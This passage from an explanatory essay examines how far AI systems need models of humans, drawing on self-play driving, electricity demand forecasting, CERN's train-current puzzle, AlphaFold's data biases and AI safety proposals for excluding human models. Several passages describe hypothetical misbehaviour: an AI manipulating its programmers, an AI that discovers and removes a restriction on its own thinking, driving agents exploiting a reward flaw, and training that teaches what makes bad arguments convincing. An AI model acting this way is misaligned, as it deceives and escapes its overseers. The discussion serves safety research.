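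The remaining differences can cause accidents. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that a system trained only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They trained drivers with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They also penalized some of these drivers for departing from an imitation of human driving, a method similar to the one used for Diplodocus in Diplomacy. The table compares both groups with a system trained mainly by imitation, all driving among replayed human traffic.

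| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

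Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but it barely changed the share of safe arrivals because the AI drivers also left the road more often. The replayed people couldn't react by braking or swerving, so the experiment shows how well the AI drivers fitted around recorded human movements, not how well they would negotiate with a person.

Even so, the collision results suggest that AI drivers can learn most driving skill from self-play and much of what is specific to people from a small amount of human data. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their drivers without hand-tuned rewards to teach human habits. They point out that GIGAFLOW used nine tuned reward terms. Its developers had therefore already provided some information about human habits through those rewards.

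### Human facts in a system without human drivers

A road map shows which side people drive on, information that a self-play system lacked in the corridor where two people had to pick a side. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from Applied Intuition whose drivers learned to keep left in places with left-hand traffic, without explicit instruction or examples. Some of the training maps came from such places, and the simulator penalised driving against the direction of the lane, so the drivers could learn this human convention without ever observing a human driver.

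The self-play training in *TerraTransfer++* (2026) uses no recorded trajectories, starting positions, goals, human actions or replayed traffic, but it does use detailed maps of real roads, including lane layouts and traffic controls. Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play drivers, by contrast, started from recorded positions and drove to recorded destinations, even when they had no human driving to imitate. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Zilin Wang (2026) reports adapting a driving system to a very different city using only that city's map and some descriptive information.

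Developers also build facts about people into the reward. A stop sign has no physical effect on a car, so a driver trained by self-play has no reason to stop at one unless developers add a penalty. They also use what they know about people to decide what the drivers will meet in simulation, which is how the drivers learn about behavior such as jaywalking. Wu and colleagues added jaywalking pedestrians, construction zones and crashed vehicles to their simulated roads, partly because GIGAFLOW had left such things out.

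The benchmarks rest on further assumptions about good driving, and these can conflict. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. The system described in *DriveZero* (Naiyan Wang, 2026) outscored a replay of the original human drivers on nuPlan. A high nuPlan score therefore doesn't show how well a system fits in with people.

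### Evidence from real roads

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and wrote that developers would have to transfer such drivers to physical cars before anyone could make claims about the real world. One obstacle is that these drivers learn from exact lists of nearby vehicles and lanes, whereas a real car has to detect them with its sensors. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based driver to match a self-play one, but tested it in photorealistic simulation. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) put a driver trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator into a full-size vehicle without further training on real roads, but the paper does not present the driver as a self-play system.

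The other obstacle to using self-play drivers on real roads is that they can drive differently from people. *SPACeR* (2025) names this as one of the main challenges and keeps its own drivers close to a large model of human driving. The truck company PlusAI, in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a similar combination in a commercial product. Its system trains first on more than seven million miles of expert human driving and then against self-play traffic, and a separate safety layer checks its plans. PlusAI claims that the system's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but its account gives no road results showing what self-play contributed.

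The Estonian team intends to put a self-play driver into real traffic in Tartu, but had not done so when it published *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). In simulation, its drivers usually chose the correct lane for a turn and crossed intersections without collisions. They also ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in how the reward treated stop lines at traffic lights, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The freezing robot had the opposite problem, since its planner made no allowance for cooperation. A driver trained among its own copies can learn how often they give way, but human drivers in Tartu may do so less often.

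## Forecasting electricity demand and other quantities that people disturb

Unlike a self-driving car, a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand mostly doesn't change what people do, so the forecaster only has to predict. Its target is still almost entirely human activity, because demand is the total power used by all the heaters, ovens, offices and factories that people are running. Electricity is expensive to store, so suppliers have to match demand at every moment and need a good forecast a day ahead.

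### A forecast from the calendar and the thermometer

The main French electricity provider, EDF, forecasts with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up the separate effects of a few inputs. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, used a version that can be summarised as

demand = weekday effect + time-of-year effect + temperature effects + b × yesterday's demand + c × last week's demand + long-term trend + error

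The method uses a separate model for each of the 48 half-hours in a day, so the time of day is built in, and b takes a different value for each weekday. The models were fitted to French data from January 2012 to August 2019. Many other forecasting models also take a list of public holidays as input.

These inputs reflect what people do, although none of them represents a person. A model can use "Monday" to account for offices reopening, and a temperature of 2°C to account for many electric heaters being on. Yesterday's demand is even more informative because it reflects the combined effect of everything people did that day, including things nobody recorded.

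Proxies work well here because the forecaster needs only the total. Suppose each of 10 million households has a 30 per cent chance of using its oven at seven in the evening, independently of the others. The expected number of ovens is 3 million and the standard deviation is

√(10,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 1,450

which is about 0.05 per cent of the total. A perfect model of every cook in the country could remove only that tiny error. The large errors come from whatever makes households change together, such as a cold spell or a public holiday, and the weather forecast and the calendar cover most of those. Between September 2019 and mid-March 2020 the French model's average error was 1.39 per cent of demand.

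### When every day became a Saturday

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, but Obst and colleagues count the lockdown period from the 16th because behaviour had already changed by then. Electricity demand fell, and each day's demand pattern came to resemble a Saturday's. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day of the week to the next, including the rise from Sunday to Monday. Those patterns no longer held, and the model predicted too much demand for weeks.

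Obst and colleagues tried several repairs. The most successful single one used a *Kalman filter*, a method for revising estimates as new data arrive. It keeps the shape of each effect in the model but multiplies it by an adjustable factor, and corrects the factors after each observation:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Kₜ (yₜ − ŷₜ)

Here θ stands for the factors, y is actual demand and ŷ is the forecast. The size of the correction depends on K, which is larger when the estimates of the factors are less certain. Suppose there is one factor, equal to 1, and the model forecasts 60 gigawatts when people use 54. If the estimate of the factor is very uncertain, the filter cuts it to 0.9 and would forecast 54 under the same conditions the next day. With a more certain estimate, the filter might make only a tenth of that correction and forecast 59.4.

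In some versions, Obst and colleagues greatly increased the uncertainty in the filter's factors at the date of the lockdown, a change they call a break. The table gives average errors as a percentage of demand.

| Method | 1 Sept to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
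| Model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The repair came mainly from faster updating, without any new inputs. But the researchers also used a few facts about people. They gave the filter the date of the break, which it didn't detect on its own. In the first month, ordinary updating cut the standard model's error by 1.17 percentage points and adding the break cut it by another 0.93, so nearly half of the filter's improvement depended on knowing when the government had told people to stay home.

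Updating also can't help until the new behaviour shows up in the data. To forecast the first days of the French lockdown, Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how a similar model of Italian demand had to change, scaled the changes to French demand and applied them to the French model, assuming that people in both countries would respond similarly to a lockdown. Over the first two days this model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the filter with the break and 3,005 for the standard model. It did badly later because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

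Treating every day as a Saturday was, on its own, worse than making no adjustment. Adding it to the combination, which gives more weight to methods that have recently done well, still cut the combined error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent, because its forecasts were too low when the others were too high. These are all rough generalisations about behaviour made by the researchers, not by the forecaster. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) also treats the shift in demand after a lockdown as a structural break that justifies updating the model as data arrive.

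### Counting people at work

A later crisis allows a more direct comparison between updating and information about people. In the winter of 2022–23, after gas prices soared and the French government asked people to save energy, demand ran 10.6 per cent below the level expected from the weather and the calendar. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, tested several forecasters on this period with and without data from the mobile network Orange. The most useful measure was an index of how many people were at work.

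Without the mobile data, the standard additive model had an error of 3.5 per cent. Adding the data cut this to 3.3 per cent, adding a Kalman filter instead cut it to 1.9 per cent, and adding both cut it to 1.7 per cent. The margins of uncertainty are 0.1 or 0.2 points, so the mobile data made only a small difference to each method, but nearly every method improved, usually by around a tenth. The Kalman filter reduced the error much more, but it also relies on information about people, since it updates the model using observed demand, which is a record of what they did.

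Doumèche and colleagues found that the work index had the same relationship to demand on holidays as on ordinary days, an advantage over the calendar that the error figures don't show. A calendar-based model needs separate rules for weekends, holidays and August to account for fewer people being at work. The index measures this directly, so it can still be informative when people stay at home for a new reason. But a forecaster that multiplies this count by a coefficient does not represent why anyone goes to work, and could not predict how many would stop going if the government changed the rules.

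### General-purpose forecasters

Developers now also train large models on many kinds of time series, and these models can forecast a new series without further training. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The better one, Chronos-2, received up to 48 weeks of past demand, plus temperature, sunshine and a flag for Sundays and public holidays.

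| Forecaster | Training on local demand | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last day of the same type | None | 5.24% |
| Chronos-2, past demand only | None | 3.40% |
| Chronos-2, all inputs | None | 2.44% |
| Specialised network | 1 year | 3.32% |
| Specialised network | 8.75 years | 2.34% |

Chronos-2 was therefore almost as accurate as a network trained on nearly nine years of local data. All the models with weather inputs used reconstructed weather instead of forecasts, so their errors would be larger in daily operation.

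Hertel and colleagues also measured how much each input contributed. They divided the inputs into seven groups, ran the model with all 128 combinations and averaged the change that each group made to the forecast. Past demand accounted for 89 per cent of the total and the holiday flag for 4.5 per cent. Even so, both models had trouble on days close to public holidays, including 4 October 2024 and 20 June 2025, which were Fridays after a Thursday holiday, when many people take an extra day off. A behavioural model might predict these extra days off from the circumstances, but Hertel and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of adding inputs for things like long weekends and school holidays. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) also finds that Chronos-2 is particularly weak on rare events.

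Adding unreliable inputs can also make a forecast worse. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, gave Chronos-2 the next day's temperatures and solar and wind generation in California. After further training on local data, its error was 2.13 per cent when these inputs were exact, 2.55 per cent without them and 3.75 per cent when they were very noisy. Inputs from a model of humans could also make a forecast worse. A poor prediction of how many people will be at work tomorrow may be worse than none, unless the forecaster learns how far to trust it.

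Some newer forecasting systems use news stories as input. *ElecLoad* (2026) describes one in which a language model selects relevant stories and predicts whether each will raise or lower demand, and for how long. Another can forecast demand as if an event had not happened, or for a hypothetical event. Such a system could adjust its forecast for a stay-at-home order before the first day of lockdown, which updating on new demand data could not do, because its language model has learned from human writing what people do when they are told to stay at home. Demand forecasting needs very little human modelling on an ordinary day, but a developer who wants good forecasts for unprecedented days has a reason to add a component that already does a lot of it.

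### Trains in the beam energy

People can also disturb quantities that don't describe human activity. From 1989 to 2000, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ran the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), an underground ring about 27 kilometres in circumference. To measure the mass of the Z boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, physicists needed to know the beam energy to about 1 megaelectronvolt (MeV), or roughly 20 parts per million.

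They could measure the energy very accurately, but usually only after a run had ended, so they needed a model of how it changed between measurements. Blondel, Janot and colleagues (2019), in *Polarization and Centre-of-mass Energy Calibration at FCC-ee*, a study for a possible successor to the machine, recall that a change of one millimetre in the ring's circumference altered the energy by around 10 MeV. The tides in the Earth's crust and the water level of Lake Geneva caused changes of that size.

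By the spring of 1994 the model seemed to explain everything except a rise of 5 MeV in one experiment, according to a talk at CERN by Wenninger (2017). In 1995 physicists put magnetic probes inside two of the ring's magnets. The field flickered and crept upwards except between midnight and 4.30 every day, a pattern that did not match the Moon's cycle. According to Wenninger's slides, the physicists concluded that human activity was the cause but did not yet know which activity. One physicist recalled in CERN Courier that he had suspected aircraft and sat in a car park in the Jura mountains at two in the morning to check, but the last plane had landed hours earlier.

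The cause was the railway. *The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field* (Bravin, Brun and colleagues, 1997) credits the idea to a Mr Fleury of Geneva's public utility. Wenninger credits an electrician from another company, and the CERN Courier account credits a railway engineer. In all three accounts, the person knew about stray currents rather than passengers.

Trains on the French line from Geneva run on direct current, and up to a quarter of the current that should return through the rails leaks into the ground. Some of it flowed along the metal pipe that held the beams, then passed back into the ground near a river. Surges in this current disturbed the magnets around the pipe. After a surge, a magnet's field settled slightly higher than before, and only a larger surge could then raise it further. Over a ten-hour run, these rises added a few MeV to the beam energy.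 Bravin and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the voltage on the rails, the voltage on the beam pipe and the magnetic field at the same time. On 13 November 1995, all three peaked together as the 16:50 express left for Paris. They later reproduced the changes in the field by playing a recording of the current through a similar magnet on a test bench.

The correction involved even less information about people than the diagnosis. *Precise Determination of the Z Resonance Parameters at LEP* describes an improved model of the magnets that took account of both leakage currents and temperature. In the collider's second phase, according to *Calibration of centre-of-mass energies at LEP 2*, physicists simply averaged the change in field across the available probes and converted it into energy. If E is the beam energy, B the field in the magnets and T the movements of the trains, then, with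 everything else about the ring held fixed,

P(E | B, T) = P(E | B)

Once the field is known, information about the trains or the people who decided to catch them adds nothing. The timetable helped only to identify the cause.

This worked because the physicists could measure the field during the run and correct their results afterwards. Predicting the beam energy in advance would require predicting the field, so the train timetable would be useful again, as would news of a rail strike. Demand forecasters always have to predict in advance. Their closest substitute for a field measurement is the previous day's demand, which was out of date on the first morning of the lockdown.

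### Keeping people out of the model

If proxies work this well, a developer might try to forbid a system to model people while letting it predict everything they affect. In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2015) uses the title term for this kind of limit, a hypothetical restriction that either stops an AI from modelling some chosen part of reality or allows it only a restricted class of models, which may be less accurate. If the AI can modify itself, it must also not want to remove the restriction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to do this.

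The difficulty is that most facts are linked to many others. Yudkowsky asks how to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement. The basement affects the electricity bill, the smell in the hall and what you buy at the hardware shop. An AI under pressure to predict all of these would probably build something that played the role of a model of the basement, even if it was not technically one.

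His second example is a brilliant mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so anyone who knows the rule for divisibility by nine can see that it isn't prime. The mathematician would have to forget that rule whenever 333 came up. Somebody might also ask for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), which equals 333 and is already written with 3 as a factor. To keep the mathematician from knowing this one fact, the designer has to damage ordinary arithmetic.

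Chronos-2 provides a harmless example of a stand-in, because it can use past demand to replace the regular part of the information in its holiday flag. The flag marks Sundays, but Hertel and colleagues found that it made little difference to forecasts for Sundays and Mondays, because the model had inferred the weekly pattern from past demand. Removing the flag to keep the working week out of the model would therefore barely change its forecast for an ordinary Sunday. The flag matters more for a public holiday on a Thursday, which the model can't infer from past demand.

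Yudkowsky also gives a reason for optimism, which is that a developer would want an exclusion for some practical purpose, and a partial one might be enough. It need not combine perfect prediction of everything else with total ignorance of the excluded subject. If the purpose is to prevent manipulation, a forecaster can keep its weekday effects, because knowing that demand rises on Mondays is little help in deceiving anybody. The loss of accuracy can also be small. In Doumèche and colleagues' study, the best combination of forecasters had an error of 1.8 per cent without the mobile data and 1.6 per cent with it. But those forecasters still used past demand, which an exclusion covering every trace of human behaviour would also remove, leaving little to forecast with.

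### Detecting every trace of people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work, applies the idea to minds. A "genie" is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and a behaviorist genie is not allowed to model minds in more detail than an approved class of models permits. This restriction is meant to prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers and to prevent *mindcrime*, in which an AI simulates a person in such detail that the simulation could itself suffer. The entry suggests that such an AI might still achieve a great deal through its understanding of materials and technology.

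One design would detect problems that might require a model of a mind and send them to the approved models. It needs a reliable way to tell every time the AI tries to model a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans". The beam energy at CERN fits this description because people caused an unexplained rise in it. Expert physicists did not at first recognise the cause, so a detector would have to find human influence that specialists had missed. If it did, it would flag a problem that was solved with a set of magnetic probes. A detector broad enough to catch every case would also interrupt a lot of work that doesn't involve anything close to a model of a mind.

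The entry's alternative is an AI that is built from known algorithms, does not improve itself, and takes up a new subject only after human monitors approve it. Arbital acknowledges that this would take sustained vigilance, especially if the monitors had to check a new area of human modelling every second. According to the entry, distant alien civilisations should be easier to exclude than people, who are closely connected to the other things the AI models. No such civilisations are visible, and leaving them out shouldn't upset the rest of the AI's model.

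A commenter below the entry objects that developers would be unlikely to accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. The French figures suggest that the loss depends on which models of humans are banned, since a ban on psychological models would not have made the demand forecasts worse. The commenter also doubts that the restriction makes AI much easier to control, arguing that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in another way. That is a good argument against relying on exclusion to prevent manipulation. It is a weaker argument against using exclusion to prevent mindcrime, because even an AI with no hostile aims could harm a detailed simulation of a person.

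An exclusion might also fail because the AI notices it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI whose makers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI discovers the block, suspects that a hostile intelligence put it there, and removes it to be sure it is still serving its real makers. The post concedes that this is a single scenario, open to many objections, and it isn't about human models. But an AI that could not model people would have even more chances to notice the gap. Its errors would follow a weekly cycle and shrink in the small hours. The physicists at CERN needed little more than that kind of pattern to work out that people were involved.

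## Protein structure and the proposal for AI confined to science

People disturbed the beam energy at CERN, but they have no influence on how a natural protein folds. Protein structure is therefore a good place to look for a capable system that has no use for a model of humans. The best-known candidate is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which Shah used as an example when he and Garrabrant discussed whether scientific AI could work without such models.

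### What AlphaFold learns from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented the second version of AlphaFold in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. At the time, researchers had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins but knew the amino-acid sequences of billions.

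AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, the known structures of a few relatives. It predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The related sequences carry information about shape because amino acids that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve. Suppose that in half of the relatives position 20 has a positive charge and position 90 a negative one, and in the other half the charges are reversed. Each position is equally likely to be positive or negative, but knowing one charge determines the other, so the positions share one bit of mutual information. This pattern suggests that the two positions attract each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold relies heavily on such evidence, and its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related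 sequences.

The network keeps a table with an entry for each pair of positions and repeatedly updates it from the related sequences. It also updates the entries in groups of three, because the distances in a real object have to fit together. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be 12 from C. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) A second part of the network starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one into place. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

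In training, the main measure of error compares the predicted atoms with those in an experimental structure, from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn. In simplified form, it is

L = average over i and k of min( c, ‖xᵢₖ − yᵢₖ‖ )

Here xᵢₖ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, yᵢₖ is its experimental position, and c is a cap that keeps a few very large errors from dominating the total. The experimental structures come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, and all appeared there by 30 April 2018. Jumper and colleagues also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences and kept the confident predictions. They trained the final version on both experimental and predicted structures, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions.

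In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error in predicting protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. None of AlphaFold's inputs or targets describes anything a person does, and nobody scores how it reaches an answer. A model of humans would help AlphaFold only if some fact about people improved its predictions of where atoms are.

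### Traces of the people who chose the proteins

Such a fact could exist because the PDB contains only proteins that people chose to study and whose structures they managed to solve. The main experimental method, crystallography, works best on small, compact, soluble proteins. Membrane proteins and flexible or disordered proteins account for roughly 20 to 30 per cent of genes but less than 2 per cent of entries, according to *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* (Wankowicz, 2025). Drug targets and enzymes are overrepresented. Even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids when Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to the rest in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

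Jumper and colleagues corrected for part of this imbalance by grouping similar sequences and sampling each chain in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A family with 100 chains in the archive therefore counts about as much as a family with one. Weighting cannot add families whose structures nobody has solved, because the archive has no chains from them.

The archive also affects what counts as a correct answer. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold's training target is the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". If x is the sequence, y the shape and D the event that someone deposits the structure, the network learns

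P(y | x, D) = P(y | x) × P(D | x, y) / P(D | x)

If people's choices depend only on which protein it is, the last two terms cancel, and the choices affect only how much data there is on each protein. The choices distort the answer if the chance of a protein being deposited also depends on its shape. Suppose a protein spends half its time in shape A and half in shape B, and A is nine times as likely to yield a usable crystal. Then 90 per cent of the entries will show A, and a network trained on them will favour A.

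The imbalance in the data is a sampling bias, and the network can learn it without representing what crystallographers want or believe. It would learn the same thing if a fault in the X-ray equipment had caused the imbalance, because the data would be identical. At most, the sequence is a statistical proxy for what laboratories tend to publish.

Some proteins have two stable folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a test on 92 of them whose alternative folds were in AlphaFold's training data. Researchers generated about 300,000 structures and had a success rate of 35 per cent. They succeeded with one of seven proteins whose alternative folds were not in the training data. Seven proteins are too few for a firm comparison, but AlphaFold 2 also predicted some structures that conflicted with strong evidence from related sequences,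 which suggests that it had memorised those structures.

### How far newer predictors depend on past entries

Newer programs also predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, will sit in a protein. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules, all released after the programs' training data ended in September 2021. A prediction counted as a success if it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position and reproduced its contacts with the protein.

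They then found the most similar complex in the training data. Their measure multiplies the overlap between the two binding pockets by the overlap between the two molecules' positions and chemical features, so a complex that shares 80 per cent of the pocket and half of the rest scores 40 out of 100. All four programs did better as this similarity rose. A conventional physics-based program did about equally well on all the complexes when it received the correct protein shape and pocket, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder. Boltz-2, a newer program trained on over 25,000 additional entries of the same kind, was no better on unfamiliar complexes.

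These data reflect human priorities. The largest cluster of similar complexes in the test contains 171 structures of the main protease of SARS-CoV-2, an enzyme that many groups tried to block during the pandemic. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that several programs of the AlphaFold 3 type placed more than 80 per cent of molecules correctly in a blind challenge on antiviral compounds. But a simple method that fitted each molecule to known examples placed about 70 per cent correctly. The programs probably do well on this enzyme because fear of the virus led people to produce many examples, which are all the programs need from that history.

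Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) report an apparent exception in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They tested 489 molecules that bind to another protein from the same virus. AlphaFold 3 placed roughly 70 per cent of them within 2 ångströms, and its accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a molecule resembled one in the training data. However, all the molecules bind at the same site, and up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules for this protein were in public databases before the programs' training data ended. Kim and colleagues also compared only the molecules' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared pockets and positions too. The two results are compatible because a new molecule that binds in a familiar way is dissimilar by Kim and colleagues' measure but similar by Škrinjar and colleagues' measure.

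Data on drug activity may contain more information about individual people. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a classifier to predict from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. A correct author was among its top five predictions 60 per cent of the time. They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein, using only the protein's identity and the classifier's author predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model that received the molecule's structure.

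The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. A chemist who spends years on one protein will publish many molecules that act on it, so a molecule's resemblance to her work is a useful clue that it acts on that protein too. A system that used this clue would have a crude behavioural model of chemists. But the guesses about authors also contain a lot of chemical information, since Blevins and Quigley could recover many structural features from them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary drug-activity models rely on authorship. Testing those models on authors absent from their training data, as Blevins and Quigley recommend, would be more informative. AlphaFold has less opportunity to learn chemists' habits, because most of the proteins it trained on were produced by evolution, not designed by chemists.

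### Hubinger's proposal

AlphaFold does one job, whereas a STEM AI would solve problems across science, engineering and mathematics. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes training such a system purely on abstract problems in these fields and using *transparency tools*, which are methods for examining what a network computes, to make sure that it isn't modeling anything outside its sandbox.

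Like Kumar and Garrabrant, Hubinger expects a system that doesn't model humans to be much less able to trick them. He also suggests that modelling an agent such as a human makes a system more likely to become an agent itself, so avoiding human models could make other safety conditions easier to enforce.

Garrabrant's main reason is that inspectors could enforce a ban on all human models more easily than a ban on manipulation. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, people might be able to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. Even a ban on all human models would need a threshold, as in demand forecasting, because AlphaFold contains harmless traces of human activity.

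Hubinger did not think the sandbox would be enough on its own, because a model that considers only scientific problems could still create another model that considers other things. He also expected that the best possible STEM AI would have goals that put it at odds with people. Shah worried that a far more capable STEM AI would study people to gain resources.

Hubinger was unsure whether a STEM AI could compete with other advanced AI. Machine learning had made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but it wasn't clear whether the same methods would handle difficult scientific problems as well as they handled language. A system confined to science also could not do many of the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He thought this might be acceptable if the purpose was to cure major illnesses or develop new technology, since the economic benefits could exceed those of any other kind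 of advanced AI.

Hubinger thought a more serious problem was that a STEM AI would be useless for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't think about humans, so it can't think about how to align an AI with them. None of his other ten proposals has this limitation. A STEM AI could therefore produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggested that developers might focus it on projects such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), but he was unsure that this would be possible or would help. A brain emulation would also be about as detailed a model of a human as possible, although the system would produce this model rather than contain it.

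### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

Garrabrant argued that developers may be able to build STEM AI, that it may be safer than AI that models people, and that it may be enough to save the world. He gave the last claim only a small chance, but thought all three were likely enough to hold together that the idea deserved a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim. Neither expected the plan to work, and they differed mainly about the alternative, because Shah was more confident that people could oversee AI that models them.

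Shah thought that superhuman scientific work without human models was almost certainly possible in some cases, and gave AlphaFold as an example. But he would probably bet against an AI being trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people. Human reasoning evolved over a very long time, and a system that can't learn from people would have to go through something comparable. Shah expected that learning from people would nearly always be easier.

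Garrabrant was less sure that people have so much to teach. He thought developers could use general ideas about good decision-making without putting much information about humans into the system. But he had persuaded Shah that people who grade a system's reasoning do add some information about humans, because there seems to be no neat standard of good reasoning independent of humans.

AlphaFold's training uses feedback on results alone, but a physics system might also be graded on its reasoning. Suppose it correctly solves one problem with a long calculation and another with a short argument from symmetry. An automatic check of the answers would give both the same score. A physicist who grades the reasoning may prefer the short argument because she finds it clearer, while another may trust the calculation more. After thousands of grades, the system will have information about what its graders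 find convincing, which is also the information it would need to make a bad argument look good.

Developers could avoid the problem by grading only results, but the system may then reason in ways that nobody recognises or can check. This is a fairly small drawback for AlphaFold, because a laboratory can test a predicted structure. It would be a much larger drawback for a system that designs a new technology, because testing the technology might take years or be dangerous. Garrabrant argued that the two risks were different in kind and that researchers should therefore work on both. He did not claim to know which was greater.

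### Specialised predictors and language models

Shah's bet has held up so far. The leading structure predictors of 2025 and 2026, such as AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix, are specialised models that learn mainly from molecular data. DeepMind's AlphaGenome (2025), which predicts the effects of DNA sequences, similarly learns from laboratory measurements. But developers who want a system to work across many fields usually start from a language model trained on human text. Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses and research plans, is built on Gemini, and a version of Claude planned the rover's drive on Mars. No well-known general scientific system from these years learned to reason without human text, although work on machine-made proofs comes closer.

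This doesn't show that the alternative is impossible, because developers with a capable language model have had little reason to try it. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether scientific data can teach general reasoning. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, on 1,000 proteins with known structures. For each protein, a program generated 12 questions, such as whether two given amino acids touch, and calculated the answers from the protein's coordinates. The model also had to learn the protein's geometry.

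They then tested the model on ten benchmarks of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning, without giving it any protein structures. Its average accuracy rose from 45.09 to 48.33 per cent. When they replaced the protein answers with answers computed from a random arrangement of points, the gain was only 0.92 percentage points. When they shuffled the answers, accuracy fell slightly. The improvement therefore depended mostly on real structures rather than practice with the question format.

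These results give Garrabrant some support, since the answers came from the positions of atoms and still improved performance on other subjects. But the model had been trained extensively on human text and already scored 45 per cent before the protein training. In a separate series of runs with 50 to 4,000 proteins, the gain peaked at 3.7 points with 2,000. A simpler version of the training made no clear difference to another language model, Gemma 4. Protein data can add to what a model has learned from human text, but the study did not test whether it could replace that text.

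As a compromise, a developer might train a language model only on scientific papers. This would exclude novels and private messages, but training would still reward modeling the writer, because the next sentence of a paper depends on what its author wants to show and which objections she expects from reviewers. Removing every paper on psychology wouldn't change this, because the author of a paper about enzymes also has a claim to defend.

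## Formal proof and program search

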